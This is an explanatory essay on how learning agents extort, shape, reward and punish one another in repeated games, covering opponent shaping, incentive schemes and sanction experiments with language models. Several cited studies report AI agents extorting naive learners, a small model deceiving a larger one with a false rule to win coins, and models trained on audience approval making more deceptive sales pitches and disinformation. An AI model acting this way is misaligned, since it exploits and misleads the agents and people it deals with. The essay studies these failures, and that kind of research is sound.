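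The extortionate programs beat their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, averaging €0.192 and €0.208 per round compared with €0.235 and €0.237. Cooperating 10% less often against the more extortionate program cost a person about €0.011 per round and the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues see refusing to cooperate in this way as a form of punishment. More than half of the participants said that equality had influenced their decisions.

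The programs also differed in their first moves. The generous ones cooperated, while the extortionate ones defected and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a person had to cooperate first and take a loss before seeing any benefit. Some of the difference in results may therefore reflect people learning slowly rather than preferring fairness.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* supports this explanation. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may also have seen less point in punishing a machine. Either way, human resistance is a weak safeguard against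 an extortioner that people know is a machine.

### How learning programs find extortion

Press and Dyson found extortion through algebra, while learning programs arrived at it through opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced opponent shaping with LOLA, which uses ordinary moves where LIO uses payments.

An ordinary learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its own return given the two agents' current policy parameters. A LOLA agent instead raises

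V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the other agent's next update. That update depends on how the LOLA agent plays now, so the calculation includes its influence over what the other agent learns.

Two LOLA agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When LOLA played against a naive learner, which ignores its effect on its partner's learning, LOLA scored somewhat higher. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) reports scores of −1.30 for LOLA and −1.52 for the naive learner with the prison-sentence payoffs. Both did better than the −2 each would have received from mutual defection, but LOLA gained about 1.5 times as much.

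LOLA looks only one update ahead and assumes its partner is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each LOLA agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) removes the first limit by treating the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game. M-FOS chooses a policy for an episode, the other agent plays against it and updates, and M-FOS chooses again. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the sequence of policies that earns the most reward over all the episodes, without access to the other agent's learning rule.

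Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. The learner's cooperation rose and fell in response, and its average score dropped below −2. A zero-determinant extortioner could not have pushed the learner's score that low, since an opponent that always defects gets at least −2 in every round.

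The researchers also trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next policy and calculate a best reply before playing. M-FOS settled on something close to zero-determinant extortion. The naive learner lost more than this opponent because it took time to respond whenever M-FOS changed its policy. A similar delay left a worker at the lever without pay, and in both cases the delay turned a poor bargain into exploitation.

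### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models. They used two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, which chose each move by producing a single token. The naive copy updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes and had a running count of the outcomes so far in its prompt. The table gives average scores per round after training:

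| Game | Each player, without a shaper | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent ended up with far less than the mutual-defection payoff of 1, which it could have had by refusing to cooperate. The shaper first sharply reduced its own cooperation, then held it steady at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. Opponents that started out more cooperative did slightly worse. Those that started at about 75% cooperation ended with 0.01, compared with 0.07 for those that started at about 25%.

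By the end of training, the opponent could have gained about 0.9 per round by defecting. The reported scores may therefore reflect a temporary stage in the opponent's learning. But a policy that almost always cooperates changes slowly, so the shaper could keep extorting the opponent for some time before it adapted.

Shaping does not always hurt the opponent. In Stag Hunt, one of the other games, two hunters do best by both going after a stag, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Without a shaper, 90% of pairs settled on hares. The shaper moved every pair to stags because that outcome was best for the shaper too.

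In the last game, the researchers gave the shaper extra reward for mutual cooperation, and it got its opponent to cooperate as well. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both scores, but in equilibrium it would then cooperate while its opponent defected, because its reward would not depend on how the total was divided.

### What happens when both can extort?

In all of these examples, only one agent shaped the other. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes how two M-FOS agents that train against each other end up cooperating reciprocally. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) reports that ordinary learning can produce the same result without a special mechanism for predicting or tracking another agent's updates.

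Their agents were small neural networks with a memory of the whole episode. They played 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were those of the prison-sentence version plus 2, so mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. The researchers tested A2C, a standard training algorithm, and their own method, PPI, in which the agent learns to predict how the game will continue and uses those predictions to choose its moves. They studied the process in stages.

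1. They trained an agent against fixed opponents whose probabilities of cooperating they drew at random. The agent learned to work out how its opponent was playing and to switch to the best reply, all within one episode. This is in-context learning: the agent's behaviour changes with what it has seen, while its network stays the same.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing so that the frozen agent's best reply was to cooperate on unequal terms.
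3. They paired two agents that had learned to extort. Each could still adapt within an episode, so each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and training reinforced the change.
4. They trained new agents with both kinds of partner from the start. Each played half its episodes against another learner and half against random fixed opponents, without being told which was which. With either training method, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

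The third result is consistent with the finding that two extortioners get nothing from each other. That finding concerns zero-determinant extortioners, which never change their strategy, whereas the agents in the third result could still give in.

Two further tests support the explanation. Without the fixed opponents, the learners ended in mutual defection. They also did so when the fixed opponents remained but each agent was told whom it was facing. The second test is more informative because the agents still met varied partners but no longer had to infer anything about them during play. Without that need, they did not develop the adaptability that had made learners open to extortion, and they did not learn to cooperate.

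The final result is better supported than some of the steps leading to it. In the second stage, the PPI extortioner averaged about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner averaged about 1.25, so its victim can have averaged at most 0.5. Weis and colleagues suspect this extortioner had found a complex adversarial strategy against that particular victim. In the third stage, pairs of A2C extortioners moved toward cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection. All the experiments used the same two-player game and networks much smaller than a language model.

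### Who is at risk?

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several language models against copies of themselves with ordinary reinforcement learning. The models became greedy in all three games, which fits what Weis and colleagues found when their agents met only other learners. Adding earlier versions of the same model as opponents did not prevent the greed, so the variety that helps may have to come from partners with quite different strategies.

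They then tested what a greedy learner could do to a stronger model that was not learning. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players each get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, exchange messages and say how many coins they want. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The smaller model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both target models ran at low reasoning effort, so the results may not hold for stronger models.

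The outcome was different when the fixed opponent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method. This method favours actions that help the other player when the agent has recently been doing well, and that hurt the other player when the agent has been doing badly. The resulting policy resembles tit-for-tat, and a new learner trained against it came to cooperate. These agents also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. In Trust-and-Split they averaged 44.9 per round to their partners' 37.1, although the results varied considerably between runs.

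Neither target was learning, so the outcome depended on each one's fixed strategy. GPT-OSS-120B's strategy made deception profitable, while the Advantage Alignment model's made cooperation the better choice. This also qualifies the advantage Hilbe and colleagues found for the slower population, because refusing to adapt helps an agent only if its strategy already gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

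Extortion can leave even the victim better off if the two agents would otherwise defect against each other. In Press and Dyson's example, the victim gets 1.91 instead of 1. If the two would otherwise have cooperated, the victim loses more than a third of its payoff. A victim that adapts slowly to a partner that keeps changing its terms can lose even more, scoring less than if it had refused. Weis and colleagues describe a route from extortion to cooperation, but it requires both agents to be able to put pressure on each other, which a learner facing a more capable shaper cannot count on.

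## How do incentives between agents become self-reinforcing loops?

When two extortionate learners interacted, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and training strengthened the change. Incentives can start a similar process, in which agent A's payment changes what agent B does, B's new behaviour changes A's earnings, and A's next update changes the payment again. Chelărescu warned that "self-enforcing feedback loops between agents" could produce undesired behaviour, but gave no example.

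A simple calculation, not based on any particular algorithm, shows when such a loop grows. If each agent answers the other's last deviation from normal behaviour with one g times as large, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.12 after 20 rounds when g is 0.9 but grows to 6.7 when g is 1.1. When the agents respond differently, the outcome depends on whether the product of their two factors is above or below 1. If one agent multiplies by 1.5 and the other by 0.6, the deviation shrinks by a tenth with each pair of replies, so an agent that responds weakly can offset one that overreacts.

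A self-reinforcing loop can build cooperation rather than cause harm. If A pays B more for extra work, and B works more when paid more, cooperation grows until the loop reaches some limit, such as LIO's cap on payments.

These loops are hard to analyse because each payment changes which outcomes are stable while the agents are still learning. Yang and colleagues list this as an open question, since earlier work on whether learners converge mostly assumed fixed rewards. The difficulty doesn't arise in their proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because B's behaviour there has no effect on what A learns to pay.

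### Payment and effort

In LIO as the researchers ran it in larger games, the giver does respond to the recipient's behaviour, and it also counts the cost of paying. Suppose cooperating costs B 1. B then cooperates more often when the payment is above 1 and less often when it is below. A raises the payment as long as extra pay changes B's behaviour enough to be worth the cost. Once B cooperates very reliably, extra pay has almost no effect, so A lowers it. If we call the level of cooperation at which A switches from raising to lowering its target, the two agents pass through four stages:

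| Payment | B's cooperation | What the next updates do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Above A's target | Payment falls, cooperation rises |
| Below 1 | Above A's target | Payment falls, cooperation falls |
| Below 1 | Below A's target | Payment rises, cooperation falls |
| Above 1 | Below A's target | Payment rises, cooperation rises |

The fourth stage leads back to the first. In this simplified version of LIO, nothing makes the swings smaller, because A reacts only to B's behaviour and B reacts only to A's payment. If B's cooperation falls far enough in the third stage, extra pay again has little effect, and A may stop paying altogether. The cycle harms both agents, because B is underpaid for its work in one half and A goes without that work in the other.

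Yang and colleagues saw cooperation lapse in Cleanup on the smaller map near episode 30,000, when an agent that had cleaned consistently stopped for a while. They explain that agents never stop exploring, so one may change its behaviour if another happens to reward it for a wrong action, but they do not identify the action. Rewards for missed shots seem an unlikely cause, because in tests at episodes 30,000 and 35,000 the harvester still rewarded successful cleaning much more than firing the beam and missing.

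In tests after episode 40,000, the harvester rewarded misses as well as hits. By then, its real partner probably no longer missed. The network that sets the rewards receives the map and a signal showing whether the other agent fired its beam. When every shot hits, a network that rewards all firing does as well as one that checks the river. Reliable cooperation had therefore removed the misses that kept the rewards accurate.

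If the cleaner then began to miss, it would still receive its incentive, and the network would learn to tell the two apart again only from the harvester's loss of apples. This loop should eventually correct itself, but only after some bad episodes. Yang and colleagues observed only the misplaced incentives, not the whole sequence.

They suggest keeping more random exploration, so that recipients keep making the mistakes that givers learn from. Payments stayed accurate in Escape Room, where agents explored at least 10% of the time with two players and 30% with three, compared with 5% in Cleanup. The games differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that exploration kept the payments accurate. More exploration also means more accidental defections, which can be harmful if the other agent retaliates.

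### Retaliation after a mistake

Two players, A and B, both use tit-for-tat with Press and Dyson's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0). They cooperate in every round until A defects by accident. In the next round, B copies that defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, so each alternates between 5 and 0 and averages 2.5 instead of 3.

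Tit-for-tat answers each defection with one defection, so g is 1 and the effect of a mistake neither grows nor dies out. A second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If mistakes keep happening at random, however rarely, the players spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half taking turns defecting and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average payoff is 2.25 per round, the same as for two players who choose at random.

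The same rule also sustains cooperation, because a player that defects on purpose gets 5 once and then faces defection in return. It is hard to keep this deterrent while preventing accidental defections from setting off long runs of retaliation. If both players forgive a quarter of defections, g falls to 0.75, and an accident leads to three retaliations on average before cooperation returns. More forgiveness would restore cooperation sooner, but if a player forgives more than a third of defections, its partner does better by defecting every other round than by always cooperating.

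Retaliation becomes more dangerous when each reply can be harsher than the offence, as when agents fine one another. In that case g is above 1, and a single accident can set off a series of ever larger penalties.

### Competing for approval

Agents can also create a self-reinforcing loop by competing for a third party's favour. If customers choose the most persuasive of several sellers, each seller has a reason to exaggerate a little more than its rivals, which gives the rivals a reason to exaggerate more in turn.

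*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learn from a simulated audience's choices. They wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two messages from the same source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personas, who gave their opinions and each picked one message.

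The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience members had thought of both messages. GPT-4o then checked messages written from 1,024 new sources in each task for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

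| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all the kinds of harmful content, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after either kind of training. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated customers.

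The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained by imitation and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. The imitation-trained model's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The election figures also combine results from different models. Only the social media pair, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, comes from a single trained model.

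Some of the relative increases also reflect small numbers of messages. The 14.0% rise, for example, is a change from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27. El and Zou averaged three passes of the judging model, which reduces judging errors but does not show how much the result would vary if they retrained the models. Deception also did not always bring success, since Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% after imitation training while its win rate in sales hardly changed.

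The experiment covers only half of the loop. Approval changed the models' behaviour, but the audience did not learn, and the models did not retrain against improved rivals. The two trained versions of Llama each beat the untrained model by about 6 points in sales, but when they competed with each other, the margin was only 0.5 points. Both also misrepresented products slightly more often than before training. This suggests that a seller that trains first may gain customers but lose that advantage if its rivals train too, leaving customers with less honest pitches.

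### Rewarding each other for nothing

Agents that reward each other directly might abandon the task if giving rewards doesn't reduce their own and each can earn more from the other than from the environment. In LIO's version of Cleanup, two agents that gave each other the maximum reward of 2 at each of the 50 steps would each earn 100 per episode without picking an apple.

Free gifts are not enough for such a loop, because each agent must also learn that giving brings gifts in return. LIO makes this unlikely, because it trains an agent's incentive function on that agent's environment reward and leaves out the incentives it receives from others. Lupu and Precup's agents, which could not tell generous partners from others, almost stopped giving.

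MATE, the method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, comes closer to meeting both conditions. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes the exchange:

1. An agent checks whether its situation is improving or deteriorating. If it is not deteriorating, the agent sends each neighbour a token worth x.
2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. If the result passes, it replies with a positive token, and otherwise with a negative one.
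3. Each agent adds the largest token it received in the first step, and the replies to its own tokens, to the reward from which it learns.

In the payoff table that Altmann and colleagues give for MATE, two cooperators each gain 2x, where x is the token's value. With the prison-sentence payoffs and a token of 1, each gets −1 + 2 = 1 instead of −1. Neither gives up any reward, so the exchange adds 4 to their total. The added reward supports cooperation here because the table assumes that two defectors exchange no tokens.

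The exchange rule may let agents reward each other for defecting. Suppose an agent sends tokens when its latest reward is at least as high as its average. Two agents that always defect are exactly at their averages, so they would send each other tokens. The tokens would add 2 to each agent's reward of −2, for a total of 0. If one of them switched to cooperating, it would get −3 plus a token worth 1, for a total of −2. Neither would therefore have a reason to switch, although both would do better with mutual cooperation.

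This possibility follows from the rule but has not appeared in an experiment. The wider worry, that agents will exchange rewards instead of doing their task, has also been argued but not demonstrated. Lupu and Precup raised it about large gift budgets, and Yang and colleagues warn that payments without any cost could become "profligate", but neither team observed agents giving up a task to reward each other. The zero-sum rule would prevent this, since two agents that exchange equal gifts would gain nothing.

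### When the payoffs change

A fixed incentive can also lose its effect because the environment changes. For MATE to make cooperation at least as good as defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its token must satisfy

x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3).

The first term applies when the other player defects. Cooperating then yields S + x, which must be at least P. The second term applies when the other player cooperates. Cooperating then yields R + 2x and defecting yields T − x, so x must be at least (T − R)/3.

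With the prison-sentence payoffs, the two terms are 1 and 1/3, so a token of 1 is just enough. If every payoff grows tenfold, the token has to be 10. The table shows what one player gets if the token stays at 1:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, original payoffs** | 1 | −2 |
| **Defect, original payoffs** | −1 | −2 |
| **Cooperate, payoffs × 10** | −8 | −29 |
| **Defect, payoffs × 10** | −1 | −20 |

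The game is the same dilemma at a larger scale, but defecting is now better in both columns.

Altmann and colleagues tested this by changing the rewards during 4,000 training rounds of 10 episodes each. In one test, the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size. In another, they started at ten times the original size and increased in steps. In a third, they shrank to less than 2% of the original size, and in the last they rose and fell while gradually fading. MATE maintained its cooperation only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards. In every other case its cooperation fell significantly, sometimes below that of learners that exchanged no incentives.

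The formula explains the failures when rewards grew, but not those when they shrank, because a token of 1 should then be more than enough. The tokens may have come to outweigh the task. If defectors also exchange them, then at 2% of the original payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 1.98 and mutual defection 1.96, and the small difference is a weak signal to learn from. This would be the first sign of mutual reward crowding out a task, but Altmann and colleagues do not report how many tokens defectors exchanged.

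LIO can adjust the incentives it gives, but only up to a cap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cap was 3, while the reward an agent gave up by cooperating grew steadily from 1 to 5. From round 2,000 onward, no incentive could exceed that loss. Some of LIO's trouble with rescaled rewards may therefore come from the cap rather than from its learning.

*MEDIATE* (2024) offers an earlier remedy for MATE's fixed token value. Agents derive a token's value from their own estimates of future reward, then agree on a common value without revealing those estimates. A designer no longer has to pick the right value, but the agents need a way to reach agreement.

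### Paying the difference

DRIVE, which Altmann and colleagues introduced in January 2026, has no token to set. With one neighbour, an agent's report of its latest reward leads to these adjustments:

- difference = neighbour's average reward − reported reward
- reporting agent's new reward = reported reward + difference
- neighbour's new reward = neighbour's latest reward − difference

The reported reward cancels out in the second line, so an agent that reports its reward and receives no report in return ends up with its neighbour's average. It can do better only by helping its neighbour do better.

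Suppose one player defects and gets 0 while the other cooperates and gets −3. The effect of the exchange depends on how the cooperator has fared recently:

| Cooperator's recent average | Defector ends with | Cooperator ends with |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (both have usually cooperated) | −1 | −2 |
| −2 (both have usually defected) | −2 | −1 |
| −3 (the other has always exploited it) | −3 | 0 |

Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Their proof uses the last row, where the players swap payoffs completely, which happens only once the cooperator's average has fallen to its level under constant exploitation. A single defection between players who usually cooperate leaves the defector with about −1, the same as if it had cooperated, and the penalty becomes substantial only if it keeps defecting. DRIVE therefore tolerates accidental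 defections, unlike tit-for-tat. It was designed to use averages because comparing single rewards would let one lucky or unlucky step trigger a large transfer.

DRIVE also provably keeps working when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number or raised by the same amount. Multiplying the rewards scales the reward differences in proportion, while raising them leaves the differences unchanged. The agents rescale their returns before learning from them, so their updates do not change.

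The proof requires the same change for every agent. Altmann and colleagues give worn sensors as one reason rewards might drift, but a faulty sensor could easily affect only one agent. If one agent's rewards became ten times as large, mutual cooperation would give that agent −10 and the other −1, and DRIVE would treat the agent with −10 as exploited.

In the experiments, three of the four reward changes had no significant effect on DRIVE. When rewards rose and fell, its cooperation dipped as they neared zero, then quickly recovered. MATE did not recover from the same dips. When rewards stayed constant, the two methods performed about equally well, with DRIVE slightly ahead in the four-player coin game and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. DRIVE's advantage is therefore that changes in rewards disrupt its cooperation less.

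Between two agents, DRIVE only moves reward from one to the other, but in larger groups it can create reward. A defector loses only the largest penalty among its neighbours' replies, while each exploited neighbour receives its own full compensation. If a defector gets 0 and two neighbours have been getting −3 each, the defector ends with −3 and both neighbours with 0. Their combined reward rises from −6 to −3, and no agent gives up the extra 3. This extra reward supports cooperation here because it goes to agents that cooperate beside a defector, but the zero-sum rule would not allow it.

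DRIVE also depends on agents reporting honestly, including those that have just defected. A defector that stays silent keeps its payoff of 0 and its partner keeps −3, which restores the original dilemma. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence gives no stable advantage because the agent loses the benefits of the exchange, but in the two-player game those benefits are zero when both cooperate, so there is nothing to lose. They concede that no scheme based on what agents report about themselves can punish an agent that defects and stays silent. Their agents could not learn to stay silent because the program sent the reports automatically.

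Altmann and colleagues do not claim that learning under DRIVE will settle, even when agents report honestly. Their proofs compare the payoffs for cooperating and defecting once the averages are steady. While the agents learn, each one's behaviour shifts the other's average, which changes the reward both learn from next. The evidence that this loop ends in cooperation comes from 20 training runs per setting, all with agents that used the same learning method and followed the rules.

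## What happens when agents can punish or report one another?

Any agent that sees an offence can fine the offender or report it to whoever runs the system, so sanctions, unlike DRIVE's adjustments, do not depend on what the offender reports about itself. This makes them useful against free-riders, but imposing them takes resources that someone has to provide, and someone has to judge who deserves them.

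### Who pays for punishment?

Rewarding cooperators costs more as cooperation spreads, while punishing defectors costs less. If nine agents in a group of ten cooperate, rewarding them all takes nine payments, while punishing the one defector takes a single fine. If all ten cooperate because they expect to be fined otherwise, nobody has to pay to impose a fine.

Punishment is hard to sustain because each member would rather leave it to others. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, a person who punishes defectors provides a public good, because the whole group gains from the better behaviour but only the punisher bears the burden. People who cooperate without punishing therefore do better than those who do both. Some punishment can still get started if punishers gain more than they lose, but it can't become common because others do better by leaving it to them.

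Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) cite evidence in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that people punish non-cooperators even in one-shot encounters, where they will never meet the offender again.

### Why punishment can sustain any behaviour

One way to make punishment stable is to punish those who fail to punish. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that this can keep a large group cooperating. The same kind of punishment can also sustain behaviour that helps nobody, which is why the title includes "or anything else".

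Suppose ten agents follow three rules: perform some act that costs 1, fine anyone who doesn't, and fine anyone who fails to impose a required fine. A fine costs the sender 1 and the target 3. An agent that skips the act saves 1 but loses 27, because the other nine all fine it. An agent that doesn't fine an offender saves 1 but loses 24, because the eight agents that did fine the offender also fine the agent that didn't. No agent gains by breaking a rule alone, so the practice persists.

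This calculation doesn't include the benefit of the act, so it is the same whether the act is cleaning the river or throwing away an apple. Even if all ten agents would be better off without the rule, the first one to abandon it loses 27.

The argument shows that a bad norm can last once nearly everyone enforces it, but not that one will arise. The first enforcers would have to pay to fine almost everybody. Learning agents may also struggle to maintain such a norm, because when everyone complies, nobody fines anyone and training no longer reinforces punishing.

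### When people punish cooperators

Punishment can also fail because it targets the wrong people. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In groups of four, each person received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid each member 0.4 tokens, so contributing one left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off. Groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which members could spend a token to take three from another member.

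Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. In Boston, the average contribution was 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18.0 with it, and in Melbourne it was 4.9 and 14.1. In Athens, the average was 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it.

Herrmann and colleagues trace much of this variation to antisocial punishment, which they define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It occurred everywhere, and in some cities people punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. Contributions were lower in cities where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.90).

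Someone who contributes all 20 tokens loses 12 overall. Punishment makes this worthwhile only if a full contributor's expected fines are at least 12 tokens lower than those of someone who contributes nothing. If both face the same fines, contributing is as unprofitable as it was without punishment, however large the fines are.

Antisocial punishment may not have caused all of the difference, because cities with more of it also started with lower contributions, before anyone could punish. But even among groups that started at the same level, those with more antisocial punishment went on to contribute less.

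Revenge is a likely motive for punishing cooperators. People who had just been fined punished cooperators more, although they didn't know who had fined them. They had reason to suspect high contributors, who are the most likely to punish free-riders. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people wanted to come out ahead of others. Each token spent on punishment puts the punisher two tokens further ahead of the target, whatever the target has done. A learning agent could discover this without any desire for revenge if its training rewards it for outscoring others.

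### Norms that agents learn from each other's sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces agents that learn what to punish by watching what others punish. Each agent sees every punishment and uses what it sees to train a classifier, a network that predicts from a scene whether the group would punish the agent in it. An agent earns a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and loses twice as much for punishing anything else.

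This bonus serves the same purpose as the third rule in the ten-agent example. The designers have given agents a direct reason to punish, so the threat of a fine for failing to punish isn't needed.

In one test game, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so everyone does better if the group settles on one colour. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries, and the other half get double from green. An agent can hit another with a beam that freezes it for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards reduces the target's reward by 10 and removes it for another 25 steps.

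Over 20 runs of the berry game, the norm-learning agents were more likely than ordinary learners to settle on one colour, and they earned more on average even after punishments were deducted. They also did better over ten runs of a Cleanup variant in which the group must agree which of two kinds of pollution to remove. They punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the Cleanup variant, but they aimed more of their punishment at behaviour that departed from the group's choice.

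Some groups also settled on a mildly bad norm of planting blue berries, which no agent prefers. Switching to red would have doubled the value of each berry for half the agents and left it unchanged for the rest. If the agents happen to plant blue early on and punish free-riders, their classifiers learn to label blue planting as approved, and the group then punishes departures from it. This is evidence that groups can adopt inferior norms, but not that those norms leave a group worse off than having none. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in other games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

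The method also worked only if the classifiers stopped learning partway through training. When they kept learning in the Cleanup variant, the group's return rose early and then fell. The researchers suggest two explanations. Agents may have kept punishing cooperators by accident, which trained the classifiers to treat cooperation as punishable. Or the classifiers may have lost the ability to recognise free-riding once punishment had suppressed it. LIO's harvester seems to have lost the ability to tell hits from misses in the same way.

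Freezing the classifier prevents this, but it also makes the early norm hard to correct. A hostile agent might exploit that by punishing as often as possible at the start, although nobody has tested this attack. The classifiers learn from a random sample of all punishments, so an agent that punishes more supplies more of the examples.

### Language models that can choose to be sanctioned

Language models already have habits from training, so they may handle sanctions differently from agents that start untrained. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game like the one Herrmann and colleagues used. In each round, every copy chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally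 among its members.

Members of the sanctioning group had 20 more tokens to keep or spend on each other. Each token spent on reward gave the target 1 token, and each spent on punishment took 3 away. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. The agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
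|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

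The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All of them contributed less than the four ordinary models. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded (1.66 punishments per reward), whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished.

The models' stated reasons suggest that the reasoning models may have cooperated less because they focused on their own payoffs. The prompts described the game without setting a goal. Llama wrote about raising the project's earnings and influencing other members, while o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is true in a single round, because in a group of seven an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. Agents whose cooperation declined gave free-riding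 as a reason 28 percentage points more often than agents that became more cooperative.

However, the stated reasons may not be the real causes, and the two sets of models differ in more than reasoning. Contrary to the overall pattern, o3-mini's contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. The high-effort setting and o1-preview had only one run each, compared with five for the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

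Agents that used sanctions could still do badly. At high effort, o3-mini earned 37.0 tokens per round, less than the 40 from contributing nothing, even though its average contribution was well above zero. Punishment probably explains much of the loss, since each token spent on punishment lowers the agents' combined earnings by four.

### False reports

An agent has to give up something to fine another, which limits how freely it can do so, whereas reporting another agent can require no sacrifice and do far more damage. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt tested what language-model agents do when they can have each other removed.

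They used three simulated settings, each with written rules:

- In the social media setting, 16 to 64 agents advertise products to 64 simulated users, who each vote for one post. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- In the chatbot setting, 16 to 64 agents compete in pairs to give the answer that simulated users prefer. The rules forbid harmful and inaccurate answers.
- In the fishing setting, 4 to 20 agents share a lake with 3,000 fish at the start. The rules require sustainable catches and honest reporting.

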